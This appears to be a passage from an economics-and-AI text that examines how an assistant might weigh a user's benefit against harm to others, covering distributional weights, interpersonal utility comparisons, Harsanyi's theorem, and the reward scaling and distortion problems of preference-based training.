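The formula can also be used in reverse, to find the gain in well-being that a payment implies. If the value of time is proportional to income, as the American convention assumes, and η is 1.4, a user on $30,000 gets about 1.9 times as much well-being from the 12 minutes as a user on $150,000. Surveys that find the value of time rising more slowly than income imply an even larger difference. Poorer users may in fact gain more, for instance because their employers are stricter about lateness, or 1.4 may be too high for decisions of this kind.

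### How quickly a dollar loses its value

Nobody can observe η directly. Groom and Maddison (2015), in *Non-Identical Quadruplets*, estimated it for the United Kingdom by four methods.

One method of estimating η uses income tax rates and assumes that the government sets them so that everyone gives up the same amount of well-being. Then η = ln(1 − *m*)/ln(1 − *a*), where *m* is the tax rate on a person's last pound of income and *a* is the share of her whole income that she pays in tax. If *m* is 30% and *a* is 20%, η is 1.6. The assumption is strong, because politicians also set taxes to win votes and to avoid discouraging work.

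Another method estimates η from how people spread their spending over time. If marginal utility falls quickly, people want steady spending and won't postpone much of it when interest rates rise. If a one-point rise in the interest rate makes spending grow 0.8 points faster a year, η is 1/0.8, or 1.25. The estimate is valid only if people plan well and can borrow freely.

The third method compares how demand for something like food responds to income and to price, assuming that a person's enjoyment of food doesn't depend on what else she buys. The fourth uses surveys of happiness. Richard Layard, Guy Mayraz and Stephen Nickell applied it in *The Marginal Utility of Income* (2008) to six surveys covering more than 50 countries, and their estimates ranged only from 1.19 to 1.34. They had to assume that each step up a happiness scale is the same gain in well-being, whether from 3 to 4 or from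 8 to 9.

Across 158 British and American studies, the average η, giving more weight to more precise estimates, is 1.61 (95% confidence interval 1.18 to 2.05). Individual estimates vary far more. Of those based on spending over time, 14% are negative, which would mean that a dollar matters more to the rich, and 26% are above 5. At an η of 5, a person with five times the income would pay 3,125 times as much for the same gain. Hammitt (2026), in *Judging social priority and marginal utility*, argues that every method needs strong assumptions that people don't always recognise, and that choosing weights is therefore a matter of judgement.

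Governments have had to choose a value anyway. HM Treasury's Green Book (2026) uses 1.3 to compare households with different incomes. HM Treasury's *Discounting* (2026) uses 1.0 for the same quantity when it compares people today with a richer future population, although it cites estimates of 1.3 from Layard's team and 1.5 from later work by Groom and Maddison. The discount rate, the percentage by which British officials reduce the value of a benefit for each year it is delayed, is 3.5% at 1.0 and would be 4.1% at 1.3. The 1.0 may change, because an independent review of the Green Book's approach to discounting, announced in HM Treasury (2025), published its conclusions in June 2026.

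In the United States, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) adopted an η of 1.4 in November 2023, when it revised Circular A-4, its manual for analysing federal regulations. The revision let agencies weight costs and benefits by income but didn't require it. According to *Comparing the draft and final Circular A-4*, the revision applied to newly proposed rules from March 2024. The next administration withdrew it in early 2025. An executive order at the end of January rescinded the revision and reinstated the 2003 version, according to the economist Donald Kenkel, and *Ensuring Durability and Objectivity in Regulatory Analysis* (Dudley 2025) dates OMB's own withdrawal of the text to February. The withdrawal was a change of policy and brought no new evidence about η.

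| Source of the value | η | WTP of a person with five times the income |
|---|---|---|
| HM Treasury, for discounting | 1.0 | 5 times |
| *The Marginal Utility of Income* | 1.19 to 1.34 | 6.8 to 8.6 times |
| HM Treasury, for comparing households | 1.3 | 8.1 times |
| Circular A-4, 2023 revision (withdrawn) | 1.4 | 9.5 times |
| Groom and Maddison, later pooled estimate | 1.5 | 11.2 times |

### Weighting the user's benefit

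An assistant can correct for income by multiplying *B* by a distributional weight,

*w* = (reference income / user's income)^η,

and choosing the action with the largest *wB* − *S*. The reference should be the income of the people harmed. In principle their dollars need a weight too, but dividing both sides by that weight leaves only the ratio of the two incomes.

Suppose the people harmed by the fast route have household incomes of $60,000. The table shows the value of the 12 minutes under different weights, and the last column uses the official $19.40 an hour for everyone.

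| Household income | No weight | η = 1 | η = 1.3 | η = 1.4 | One value for all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $30,000 | $1.44 (slow) | $2.88 (slow) | $3.55 (fast) | $3.81 (fast) | $3.88 (fast) |
| $60,000 | $2.88 (slow) | $2.88 (slow) | $2.88 (slow) | $2.88 (slow) | $3.88 (fast) |
| $150,000 | $7.21 (fast) | $2.88 (slow) | $2.19 (slow) | $2.00 (slow) | $3.88 (fast) |

Without weights, only the richest user gets the fast route, and when η is 1.4, only the poorest does. The richest user loses the fast route once η passes about 0.96, and the poorest gains it once η passes about 1.06. Every value in the earlier table is above both thresholds except the Treasury's 1.0 for discounting, so for these three users, whether to use weights at all matters more than the exact elasticity.

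The result also depends on the reference income. The official $19.40 an hour is half the hourly income of a household that makes about $80,700 a year. If the people harmed had that income instead of $60,000, all three users would get the fast route at either 1.0 or 1.4, though the richest would only just qualify at 1.4, with a weighted benefit of $3.03.

At η = 1 all three users have the same weighted benefit, because the weight cancels a value of time that is proportional to income. Using a single standard value of time for everyone has the same effect. *Cost-benefit analysis and distributional weights* objects that such averages have no theoretical basis, and that safety standards based on them can make poorer consumers spend more on avoiding risk than they would like. The objection about poorer consumers is right wherever users bear the cost themselves. The claim that averages have no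 theoretical basis seems too strong when other people bear the cost, because a standard value is then equivalent to weighting with η = 1, provided that willingness to pay rises in proportion to income.

Weighting can also lead an assistant to misspend a user's own money. Suppose the fast route has a $2 toll and costs other people $1. The user on $30,000 values the 12 minutes at $1.44, so she wouldn't pay the toll. If the designer weights the time but not the toll, the time counts as $3.81, and the assistant calculates $3.81 − $2 − $1 = $0.81 and spends her $2. It should subtract the toll from the $1.44 first, then weight the result, which is −$0.56.

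A different problem is that very high and very low incomes produce extreme weights. With a reference income of $60,000 and an η of 1.4, a user on $600,000 has a weight of 0.04 and one on $6,000 has a weight of about 25. A retired person living off savings could have an income of $6,000 on paper, and the assistant would then accept about $25 of harm to others for each $1 of benefit to her. Economists who use such weights sometimes limit them, for example to between 0.5 and 5. But a minimum of 0.5 would raise the weighted benefit for the user on $150,000 from $2.00 to $3.61, and the assistant would again choose the fast route for her.

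### The case for counting every dollar equally

In 1939, Nicholas Kaldor proposed judging a change by whether the people who gain could compensate the people who lose and still come out ahead. John Hicks soon proposed also checking whether the losers could afford to pay the gainers to give up the change. Economists usually call the two together the Kaldor-Hicks test, and it is the standard defence of adding up dollars regardless of whose they are.

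The user on $150,000 passes the test because she could pay $3 to the people harmed by the fast route and still be $4.21 better off. The user on $30,000 fails because she would have to pay $3 for something worth $1.44 to her. An assistant that maximises unweighted *B* − *S* therefore takes the fast route exactly when its user could compensate everyone harmed and still be better off.

Weighting can give poorer users benefits they would rather exchange for money. At an η of 1.4, the assistant takes the fast route for the user on $30,000, which saves her 12 minutes and costs other people $3. She would rather have $2 than the 12 minutes, and the people harmed would rather pay her $2 than bear the $3 cost.

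Arnold Harberger argued in the 1970s that economists should count a dollar the same whoever receives it. One of his objections to weighting dollars by income was that it can justify very wasteful transfers. If the elasticity of marginal utility is 1.4, a dollar to a household on $30,000 counts 9.5 times as much as a dollar to one on $150,000. A scheme that took $9 from the richer household and delivered $1 to the poorer one would therefore count as an improvement, even though $8 was lost.

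Louis Kaplow, partly in work with Steven Shavell, argued that taxes redistribute better than other rules do. Suppose an assistant gives less weight to richer users. People who earn more then get slower journeys, which discourages work a little, as an income tax does. The assistant also picks the slow route for some users even when the fast one would benefit them more, in money terms, than it would harm others. A government could instead take the same amount from the rich through income tax, which would discourage work no more than the assistant does and would avoid these inefficient routes. In principle, the government could use the gain to make everyone better off.

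Critics of the revised Circular A-4 had similar worries. Kenkel told OMB that its draft departed from standard analysis, which measures efficiency. *Why Office of Management and Budget's (OMB's) social welfare function is not society's* warns of large inefficiencies when agencies weight property losses by income. With an elasticity of 1.4, $1 of damage to a household earning two and a half times the median income counts as 28 cents, so an agency would reject a measure that prevented the damage but cost median-income households 30 cents. *What OIRA peer reviewers advised regarding notable proposed updates to Circular A-4* (2025) reports that most of OMB's reviewers thought the changes on distribution were ill-advised.

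### When nobody pays the compensation

The Kaldor-Hicks test requires only that compensation be possible. Weitzman, in *Is the price system or rationing more effective in getting a commodity* (1977), objects that it "is practically never paid". An assistant that subtracts $3 in its own calculations doesn't pay it either, so the residents still hear the car and receive nothing. Over 250 working days, the user on $150,000 saves time worth about $1,800 to her, and other people bear $750 of harm.

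Hicks replied that if a society applies the test to many decisions, most people will gain from some and lose from others, and should end up ahead. This is plausible when gains fall more or less at random. But an assistant that uses unweighted dollars favours richer users in every decision of this type, and people who don't use an assistant bear the harm but never get the user's benefit.

Kaplow's argument describes what a government could do. A legislature could raise taxes on richer households to offset what they gain from their assistants. But the company that designs the assistant can't make the legislature do this, and the revenue might not reach the residents. A designer who relies on this argument assumes that someone else will correct the distribution.

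The argument also depends on three conditions. *Optimal redistribution via income taxation and market design* shows that a government should leave goods markets alone and redistribute through income tax if income doesn't affect what people will pay for goods, the government's concern for a person depends only on her ability to earn, and ability is unrelated to taste. The conclusion fails if any of these conditions doesn't hold. The first is doubtful here, because users will pay more to save time when they have more money. The result removes the presumption that taxes are always the better tool, though it doesn't show that an assistant should weight its users' benefits.

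Supporters of weights also deny that unweighted dollars are neutral. *Distributional weighting in benefit cost analysis is practical and effective* (Washington Center for Equitable Growth, 2025) argues that a dollar stands for more well-being when a poor person gains or loses it, so weights are needed to count everyone's well-being equally. In *Distributional weighting and welfare/equity tradeoffs*, Acland and Greenberg call weights that correct this bias "utility-weights" and distinguish them from weights that express a special moral concern for the poor. A designer who sets η from evidence about marginal utility is using utility-weights, but she still has to assume that one person's well-being can be compared with another's.

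Much of this disagreement would disappear if the assistant charged users the external cost and gave the money to the people harmed. The $150,000 user would still benefit, and the people harmed would be no worse off, whatever the value of η. The user on $30,000 would decline to pay and take the slow route. She might reasonably complain that richer people can pay to use the fast road, but nobody else would bear an uncompensated cost.

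### Finding out what the user earns

To apply a weight, the assistant needs to know the user's income, and asking her gives her a reason to understate it. Suppose the user who earns $150,000 truthfully values the 12 minutes at $7.21 but claims to earn $30,000. With an exponent of 1.4, her weighted benefit rises from $2.00 to $19.03. *Redistributive Allocation Mechanisms* (Akbarpour, Dworczak and Kominers, 2023) explains why this problem is hard to avoid. If a public housing authority offers better terms to applicants who expect low incomes, every applicant does best to claim a low expected income. The authority can design prices that reveal what people will pay, but no simple scheme gets them to reveal how badly off they are.

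The assistant could instead guess the user's income from their postcode, phone, job title or past purchases. As the hotel experiments showed, a one-line description of a guest can drastically change a language model's answers. More careful guesses still produce large errors when η is high. If a user on $60,000 says a trip is worth $4 to her and the assistant takes her for someone on $150,000, her weighted benefit falls from $4 to $1.11, and she gets the slow route by mistake. Postcodes can also correlate with ethnicity, so errors may fall more heavily on some groups than on others.

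Even a correct salary isn't enough to judge how much a dollar matters to the user. HM Treasury's formula first adjusts household income for the number of adults and children, because a single person lives better on $60,000 than a family of four does. A student with wealthy parents and a pensioner with a paid-off house both have low incomes, but they may not find a dollar especially hard to spare. The assistant would need to know about the user's family, savings and prospects to do much better.

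An assistant with access to email and bank statements may be able to work most of this out, but a user who lets it pay her bills hasn't necessarily agreed to let it rank her by wealth. European data protection law treats the automated prediction of a person's "economic situation" as profiling, and people have a right to object to it in some circumstances. A shop that obtained an estimate of her income could raise its price for her, and anyone who saw which routes the assistant gave her might infer part of that estimate.

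A standard value of time avoids all of this, since the assistant never needs to know the user's income. A designer who thinks η is close to 1 loses little by using it. If η is 1.4, the standard value gives too much weight to rich users' time and too little to poor users', but the designer might accept that error to avoid collecting income data.

On a business trip, the employer usually loses the hour, so the worker's own income is the wrong basis for the weight. The gain may go to shareholders, customers or colleagues, whose incomes the assistant is unlikely to know. Akbarpour and colleagues expect market prices to work better when a government allocates public resources to companies, because the revenue can do more good elsewhere. That reasoning favours leaving a firm's benefits unweighted, but only if the firm pays. Leaving them unweighted would also give well-paid users a reason to describe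 every journey as business.

A rich user may also feel badly served. She gives up time worth $7.21 to spare other people a cost of $3, and the assistant would have decided differently for a poorer user with the same trip. If she finds out, she may switch to a product that ignores external costs. Other people would then bear more harm than under an unweighted *B* − *S*, because she would also take the fast route on days when it was worth less than $3 to her. Hiding the weight would keep her for a while, but it would mislead her about whose interests the assistant serves.

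### When willingness to pay is a poor guide to need

Some people will pay more because they need a thing more, and others because they have more money. Weitzman built a small model to compare selling a scarce good at the market price with giving everyone the same ration. In the model, a person buys

*x* = *A* − *B*λ*p* + ε,

where *p* is the price, ε measures her need and λ is her marginal utility of money. *A* and *B* are constants here, and *B* is no longer the user's benefit. Weitzman takes the ideal to be what people would buy if everyone had the same income, and measures how far each system falls short by the average squared gap.

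An equal ration gives everyone the same amount regardless of need, so its error is the variance of ε. At a market price, people who need more buy more, but so do people with more money, so the error is *B*²*p*² times the variance of λ. The market does better when needs vary a lot and incomes are fairly equal, and the ration does better in the opposite case. Weitzman assumed that need and income are unrelated, which makes the comparison easy to test. The market does better if more than half of the variance in purchases at the market price remains among people with the same income.

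An assistant that values benefits in unweighted dollars behaves somewhat like a market, and one that assigns everyone the same standard value behaves like rationing. To choose between these approaches, a designer could compare the variation in willingness to pay for a faster trip among users with similar incomes with the variation across all users. For a short drive, much of the variation probably comes from whether the user is late, which favours listening to what she says. For a private hospital room, more of it probably comes from income.

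Akbarpour and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from a more general model. The designer can see a public label, such as an income band, and can use prices to learn what people will pay, but can't see how much good an extra dollar would do each person. The designer should depart from market prices when a low willingness to pay is strong evidence of hardship. This is most likely when the good is essential and relatively expensive and the designer knows little about incomes. In some of these cases, the best scheme offers a basic version free, with a queue or a lottery if there isn't enough, and charges for better ones. People who can afford to pay then tend to choose the paid version, so the designer doesn't have to verify incomes.

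In the model, ordinary prices are best for most affordable, everyday goods, even if the designer cares a great deal about inequality, because willingness to pay for them mainly reflects taste. Dworczak's *Inequality and Market Design* (2024) gives a precise condition for a simple case in which willingness to pay is spread evenly across the population and all revenue is returned to people in equal shares. With the average social value of giving someone a dollar set to 1, a single price is best if the average among people with the same willingness to pay never exceeds 2.

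The best price still needn't equal the cost of the good. Suppose a good costs 0.50 to provide, on a scale where the keenest buyer would pay 1, and a dollar is worth on average only 0.8 as much to buyers as to the population as a whole, because buyers tend to be richer. Dworczak's formula then gives a price of about 0.58. The extra 0.08 is in effect a tax on buyers, and the revenue is shared equally among everyone, including those too poor to buy. An assistant could copy the higher price by raising the break-even threshold for all its users, without learning what any of them earn. But it would have no revenue to share, and a poor user in a real hurry would face the same higher threshold as a rich one.

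## Comparing one person's gain with another person's loss

Distributional weights correct for income, but using them assumes that two people with the same income get the same well-being from a dollar. It also assumes that one person's well-being can be measured in the same unit as another's and added to it. Economists and philosophers have argued since the 1930s about whether such sums mean anything.

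### Utility numbers have no natural unit

In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed how to measure the strength of a person's preferences from her choices among gambles. Suppose the best outcome for the user with the two routes is the fast route, scored 10, and the worst is no trip at all, scored 0. If she is indifferent between the slow route for certain and a gamble with an 80% chance of the fast route and a 20% chance of no trip, the slow route scores 8. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that anyone whose choices among gambles meet a few consistency conditions has a utility function of this kind and always picks the gamble with the highest average score.

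Suppose a single neighbour on the residential street bears all the harm from the fast route. She scores a quiet evening at 10, an evening with the extra car at 7, and a night of roadworks outside her window at 0. The fast route gives the user 2 more points than the slow one and lowers the neighbour's score by 3, so an assistant that adds up points takes the slow route.

But the choice of 0 and 10 was arbitrary. If we multiply the user's numbers by ten, no trip scores 0, the slow route 80 and the fast route 100. She is still indifferent between the slow route and the same gamble, because 0.8 × 100 = 80, and all her other choices stay the same. The fast route now gives her 20 more points than the slow one, while the neighbour still loses 3, so the assistant chooses the fast route even though nobody's preferences have changed.

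If *u* is a von Neumann-Morgenstern utility function for someone, then so is *au* + *b* for any positive *a* and any *b*, and no other function is. The constant *b* drops out of every difference between options, and the scale *a* doesn't matter as long as only one person is involved. Her gambles show that going from no trip to the slow route matters four times as much to her as going from the slow route to the fast one, but they don't show how either step compares with the neighbour's evening.

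### Robbins and the replies to him

The economist Lionel Robbins argued in 1932 that no observation could settle a comparison of one person's gain with another's loss. In *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, a comment first published in 1938, Robbins (1997) explained how he came to this view by recalling a story about an Indian official who tried to explain utilitarianism to a high-caste Brahmin. The Brahmin answered that he was ten times as capable of happiness as an untouchable nearby, in effect multiplying his own utility numbers by ten. Robbins had no sympathy with him, but could see no scientific method that would prove him wrong.

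Many economists took this to mean that they should stop making such comparisons. An article in Mises Wire, which a libertarian institute publishes, agrees that they should but points out that Robbins never called comparisons meaningless. He thought economists could assume that people had an equal capacity for satisfaction, provided they admitted that the assumption was ethical. Murray Rothbard objected in *Toward a Reconstruction of Utility and Welfare Economics* that if satisfaction has no unit, "equal" capacity for it has no meaning, so nobody can assume it, even on ethical grounds.

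Other economists replied that people make these comparisons all the time and seem to get many of them right. A nurse sees the patient with the broken leg before the one with the stubbed toe. She uses their injuries, their behaviour and the similarity of human bodies to infer how much each is suffering, and most people would call that a judgement of fact. *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* makes a similar commonsense case against the view, which it traces to Robbins, that no one can know another person's mind. Drakopoulos (1989), in *The Historical Perspective of the Problem of Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, describes an intermediate group of economists who agreed that comparisons were value judgements but still based policy on them.

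The nurse's inference does assume that similar signs go with similar feelings, which she can't test. Most beliefs about other people's minds depend on the same assumption, so rejecting it would rule out much more than welfare economics. For an assistant, the more serious limit is precision. The evidence strongly supports the claim that a broken leg is worse than a stubbed toe, but it barely helps determine whether 12 minutes of one person's morning outweigh one more car in another person's evening.

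### What Arrow excluded and Sen admitted

Kenneth Arrow built Robbins's restriction into a mathematical framework in 1951. He looked for a rule that turns each person's ranking of the options into a single ranking for society. The rule uses only the order of the options in each person's ranking, so it can't take into account how strongly anyone feels or how one person's feelings compare with another's.

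Arrow proved that, with three or more options, no rule for turning individual rankings into a social ranking meets all of the following conditions, which look mild. The rule must work for any set of individual rankings and must produce a consistent social ranking. If everyone prefers one option to another, society must too. Society's ranking of two options may depend only on how people rank those two, and no single person's preferences may always prevail.

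Amartya Sen showed in 1970 how much Arrow's impossibility result depends on the missing information. He allowed the rule to use each person's utility numbers, then specified which changes to those numbers must leave society's ranking the same. If only the order within each person's list is meaningful, any change that preserves that order must leave the ranking the same, and the impossibility returns. Allowing more comparisons reduces the range of changes that must leave the ranking the same.

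| What the numbers can express | Changes that must not affect the result | Rules that become possible |
|---|---|---|
| Each person's ranking | Any that keep each person's order | Dictatorship only |
| Strength of preference within each person | Rescaling and shifting each person's numbers separately | Dictatorship only |
| Gains and losses across people | Rescaling everyone by the same factor, shifting each person separately | Adding up utilities |
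| Who is better off than whom | The same order-preserving change for everyone | Helping the worst off first |

The second row is discouraging for a designer. Suppose the assistant knew the exact von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities of both the user and the neighbour. Under Arrow's conditions, it can use only their utilities for the two routes, where the user's difference is +2 and the neighbour's is −3. Rescaling can turn +2 into any positive number and −3 into any negative one, so the assistant learns only that the user prefers the fast route and the neighbour the slow one. Perfect knowledge of each person separately is therefore no better than a pair of rankings. A rule can avoid this by using information beyond the two options, as Nash bargaining does by measuring gains from a fallback point.

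To maximise *B* − *S*, the assistant needs the third row, because it has to know whether the user gains more than the neighbour loses. It can make that comparison without knowing which of them has the better life.

### Harsanyi's theorem and its missing weights

John Harsanyi gave the best-known argument for adding up utilities in 1955. His theorem has three premises:

1. Each person's preferences among gambles satisfy the conditions for a von Neumann-Morgenstern utility function.
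2. So do the preferences of society, or of an impartial observer who judges on its behalf.
3. If every person is indifferent between two prospects, society is indifferent too.

The conclusion is that society's utility must be a weighted sum of individual utilities, plus a constant:

*W* = *w*₁*u*₁ + *w*₂*u*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*u*ₙ + *c*.

A slightly stronger version of the third premise, under which society favours anything that benefits someone and harms nobody, makes the weights positive.

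A coin toss shows where the weighted sum comes from. Suppose one option gives the user a utility of 1 and the neighbour 0, and another gives the user 0 and the neighbour 1. Tossing a coin between them gives each person an expected utility of a half. The social value of a gamble is also the average over its outcomes, so the toss has a social value halfway between those of the two options. By the third premise, anything else that gives each person an expected utility of a half must have the same social value. The same reasoning holds for every mixture of every pair of options. One person's utility must therefore trade against another's at a constant rate, which makes social value a weighted sum of their utilities.

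Harsanyi's theorem does not determine the rate at which one person's gain offsets another's loss, because its premises fix neither the weights nor the scales. On the original scales, the fast route is better for society if 2*w*₁ is greater than 3*w*₂, that is, if the user's weight is more than 1.5 times the neighbour's. If the user's numbers are multiplied by ten, the threshold falls to 0.15, so a weight has no meaning until the scales are fixed.

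In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) use the theorem to justify training AI systems to maximise a weighted sum of people's utilities. They leave the weights to the designer and acknowledge that this gives the designer power. They also point out that current practice already gives people unequal influence through the choice of who labels the training data.

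Adding a condition can make the weights equal. Mongin (2010) uses one called Anonymity, under which it can't matter which person has which utilities. The principle is attractive, but the assistant can't apply it to the user and the neighbour without solving the original problem of how to tell when a point on the user's scale stands for the same thing as a point on the neighbour's.

A different objection, raised by Sen and developed by John Weymark, is that the *u* in Harsanyi's formulas represents choices among gambles and need not measure well-being. Weymark (2012), in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen debate on utilitarianism*, a chapter first printed in 1991, calls these formulas "weighted utilitarian" rules. Greaves (2017), in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, sums up the objection by saying that Harsanyi may have shown that the overall good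 is a sum of von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities, but he did nothing to connect those utilities with well-being.

Suppose the neighbour's well-being is 100 on a quiet evening, 49 with the extra car and 0 with roadworks. Suppose also that she is cautious about gambles and chooses the one with the highest expected square root of well-being. Her utilities are then 10, 7 and 0, as before. The extra car lowers her utility, which Harsanyi's theorem uses, by 30% of its range, but it lowers her well-being by 51% of its range. Adding her utilities to other people's would therefore not give a weighted sum of well-being, whatever the weights.

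Some defenders deny that well-being has a scale of its own that the gambles could misrepresent, and say that expected utility theory supplies the scale earlier utilitarians lacked. Mongin (1994) proves a version of the theorem that covers many possible sets of preferences at once, and argues that it answers at least one of Sen's main objections. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015) strengthen the premises until the conclusion supports a utilitarian reading, though a critic can then reject the added premises. In *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, Weymark (2005) concedes that John Broome and Mathias Risse identified a feature of expected utility theory that he and Sen had overlooked, but does not think it gives Harsanyi the normative support he needs. *Harsanyi Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* reports that Broome himself calls the question of what the numbers mean "the standard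 objection".

A designer can leave the dispute over whether utility and well-being are the same thing open for longer than the other one. Even if they are the same, the assistant still has no weights for comparing one person's gain with another person's loss.

### Four ways to put two people on one scale

One way to compare the user's gain with the neighbour's loss is to imagine oneself in both positions. Arrow called this "extended sympathy", and Harsanyi built a second theorem on a version of it. An observer imagines having some chance of being the user, with the user's tastes and circumstances, and otherwise being the neighbour, with hers. Suppose the observer would choose the fast route only if the chance of being the user were at least 40%. At that point, 0.4 times the user's gain equals 0.6 times the neighbour's loss, so the gain is 1.5 times the loss and the assistant should take the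 fast route.

But observers disagree. A light sleeper might require a 60% chance of being the user, which makes the gain only two thirds of the loss. Harsanyi believed that observers who knew enough psychology would converge, because the same causes shape everyone's preferences. But knowing what made someone love silence doesn't tell an observer how much weight to give its loss. A designer could have a language model play the observer, but would have to deal with the sensitivity to wording that models showed when they priced waiting and hotel rooms.

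**Setting everyone's best and worst to 1 and 0.** This method scores each person's best outcome 1 and worst outcome 0, then adds the scores across people. Amrita Dhillon and Jean-François Mertens named it relative utilitarianism in 1999 and derived it from weakened versions of Arrow's conditions. In the example, the user gains 0.2 and the neighbour loses 0.3, so the assistant takes the slow route. Multiplying the user's original numbers by ten no longer changes the choice.

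The result now depends on which outcomes set the range. If only the two routes count, the user gains 1, the neighbour loses 1, and every conflict between two people over two options ends in a tie. Suppose the list also includes a flood in the neighbour's house, which she scores at −20. Her range grows from 10 to 30, while the user's stays the same. The car then lowers her score by only 0.1, and the assistant takes the fast route because of a flood that nobody expects. A fixed list of outcomes would prevent this kind of manipulation, but somebody has to draw it up. The method also gives a contented person, who finds her best and worst outcomes nearly alike, as much influence as someone who finds them very different.

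**Giving everyone the same variance.** Dividing each person's values by their standard deviation makes the result depend less on a single extreme outcome. Whitfill and Slocum (2025) do this in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* with the amounts people say they would pay for a better answer from a language model. They argue that rescaling is harmless because multiplying all the values by a constant leaves the best model unchanged. That is true when the same constant applies to everyone, and they describe their aim as optimising a single preference, the developer's. But dividing each labeller's values by a different constant changes how much each labeller counts.

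The division corrects a mistake if one labeller writes amounts ten times as large as another's because she is richer or likes big numbers, but it introduces one if she actually cares ten times as much, and the amounts look identical either way. *PEBS* (2026) adjusts for how each person uses a rating scale from 0 to 100, which improves the fit to held-out preferences by an average of 5.7%, with most of the gain coming from a minority who use the scale unusually. Predicting a person's choices better is a good reason to make such an adjustment, but it doesn't show whether a person with widely spread ratings feels more.

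**Counting just-noticeable differences.** Francis Edgeworth suggested in the nineteenth century that the smallest change in pleasure a person can detect should count the same for everyone. Yew-Kwang Ng defended the idea in 1975, starting from the premise that society should choose an option if half of the people prefer it and the other half can't tell the difference.

Suppose the user notices differences in journey time only in steps of about five minutes, so that saving 12 minutes counts as two steps for her. The assistant would take the fast route if an ordinary neighbour heard the extra car as one step up in noise, but the slow route if the neighbour were instead a piano tuner who heard it as four. Yet the piano tuner may mind the car no more than the ordinary neighbour does. The number of steps measures how finely a person discriminates, which can depend on training or good hearing, and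 using it to measure how much she cares requires a further assumption.

### Dollars are a fifth way

Adding up dollars also fixes everyone's scale, by setting each person's utility so that one more dollar adds one unit. Suppose a dollar adds 0.5 points on the user's original scale and 1 point on the neighbour's. The 2 points the user gains from the fast route are then worth $4, and the 3 points the neighbour loses are worth $3, as in the case where the user values her time at $20 an hour. The assistant therefore takes the fast route, although it took the slow one when everyone's utility had a range of 1.

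Multiplying the user's numbers by ten doesn't change the fast route's dollar value. A dollar now adds 5 points and the fast route adds 20, so the route is still worth 20/5 = $4. This is an advantage of using money, but comparing people's gains and losses in dollars assumes that a dollar is the same gain for everyone, rich or poor.

Distributional weights relax that assumption only for differences in income. If two people with the same income get different amounts of well-being from a dollar, even a precise estimate of η would not show it.

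### The scale of a learned reward

Developers of language models face the same problem when they train on people's preferences. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers and say which they prefer. The developer fits a reward model, which gives each answer a score, and then trains the language model to produce answers that score highly. The scores usually come from the Bradley-Terry model, in which a person prefers answer *a* to answer *b* with probability

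*P*(*a* over *b*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(*u*(*a*) − *u*(*b*)))).

This is the logit model from the chapter on stated preferences, without a price. β measures how reliably a person picks the answer with the higher utility. Only the product of β and *u* affects her choices, so the data can't distinguish a person who cares ten times as much from one whose β is ten times as large. In the model with a price, dividing by the price weight removed β, but this model has no price weight to divide by.

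Suppose one person prefers British spelling and picks the answer that uses it 99% of the time. Another badly needs the correct dose of a medicine but often can't tell which answer gives it, and picks the right one 73% of the time. With β set to 1 for both people, the two answers' scores differ by 4.6 for the first person and 1.0 for the second. An assistant that added these scores would give much more weight to the spelling than to the dose.

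Whitfill and Slocum make a similar point about a single person. Nearly everyone prefers an answer without an obvious typo to the same answer with one, and nearly everyone prefers sound medical advice to dangerous advice. Both preference rates are near 100%, so the Bradley-Terry model treats the two improvements as the same size. They add that most datasets contain only one comparison of each pair, so a developer couldn't measure how often people prefer one answer even if that frequency were informative. *ResponseRank* (2025) notes that if people compare answers only within a subject, such as code with code, the data provide no basis for comparisons between subjects.

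Whitfill and Slocum propose asking labellers about their willingness to pay. Labellers compared more than 25,000 pairs of answers and said how much of a fixed budget they would hypothetically pay to get the better one. This took roughly 6% to 10% longer than only picking the better answer. The stated value was 6.34 for a pair in which the worse answer was just a spreadsheet error message, and 0.13 for a pair in which both answers explained the nuclear family correctly. A model trained on the amounts predicted new ones with 56% less squared error than a model trained on the choices alone. Some of that improvement was inevitable, since only the first model had learned to predict amounts, but the examples suggest that labellers can express how strongly they prefer an answer when asked.

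Asking people how strong their preferences are also gives them a reason to exaggerate, as with a user's claims about her time. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that a training method can remove this incentive by counting only which side each person takes on each question. But then a large majority with a faint preference can outvote a few people with a great deal at stake, and in the worst case the result achieves almost none of the available total utility. They found only moderate losses in data on kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and language model answers. However, they estimated each participant's utilities by fitting a Bradley-Terry model to her own choices, so some of the measured differences in preference strength may be differences in how consistently people chose.

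### How much average utility preference training can lose

In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) calculate how far training on comparisons can fall short when people disagree. They define a method's distortion as the worst-case ratio of the highest average utility any policy could achieve to the average utility the method achieves. A distortion of 2 means users might get only half the average utility they could have had.

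They prove that with one comparison per user and many possible answers, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) · (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)),

however many users take part. If people choose an answer they value at 0 over one they value at 1 only 1% of the time, β is about 4.6 and the limit is about 2.34.

Suppose 19% of users value answer *a* at 1 and every other answer at 0, while the remaining 81% value *a* at 0 and every other answer at 0.1. The minority choose *a* 99% of the time. The majority only slightly prefer the other answers, so they still choose *a* about 39% of the time. Overall, *a* wins almost exactly half of its comparisons, and so does every other answer, so the data don't distinguish *a* from the others. But *a* gives an average utility of about 0.19, and the others give about 0.08. A method that picks blindly among the answers will usually lose more than half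 of the available utility.

Gölz and colleagues found that one alternative, Nash learning from human feedback, always achieves this limit. It looks for a mix of answers that no other mix would beat in head-to-head comparisons. If training can change the language model without restriction, RLHF's distortion can exceed the limit but never its square, which is about 5.5 at a β of 4.6. In practice developers keep the model close to its original behaviour, and RLHF's distortion can then grow exponentially in β.

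Their example of exponential loss has three answers. Most users love *c*, like *a* slightly and have no use for *b*, while a tiny minority wants only *b*. People mostly compare *a* or *b* with *c*, and *c* nearly always wins. The minority's firm choices give *b* slightly more wins than *a*, so *b* gets a higher reward than *a*. If the original model almost never produces *c*, training can't increase it by much and instead makes the model produce *b* rather than *a*, even though almost nobody wants *b*.

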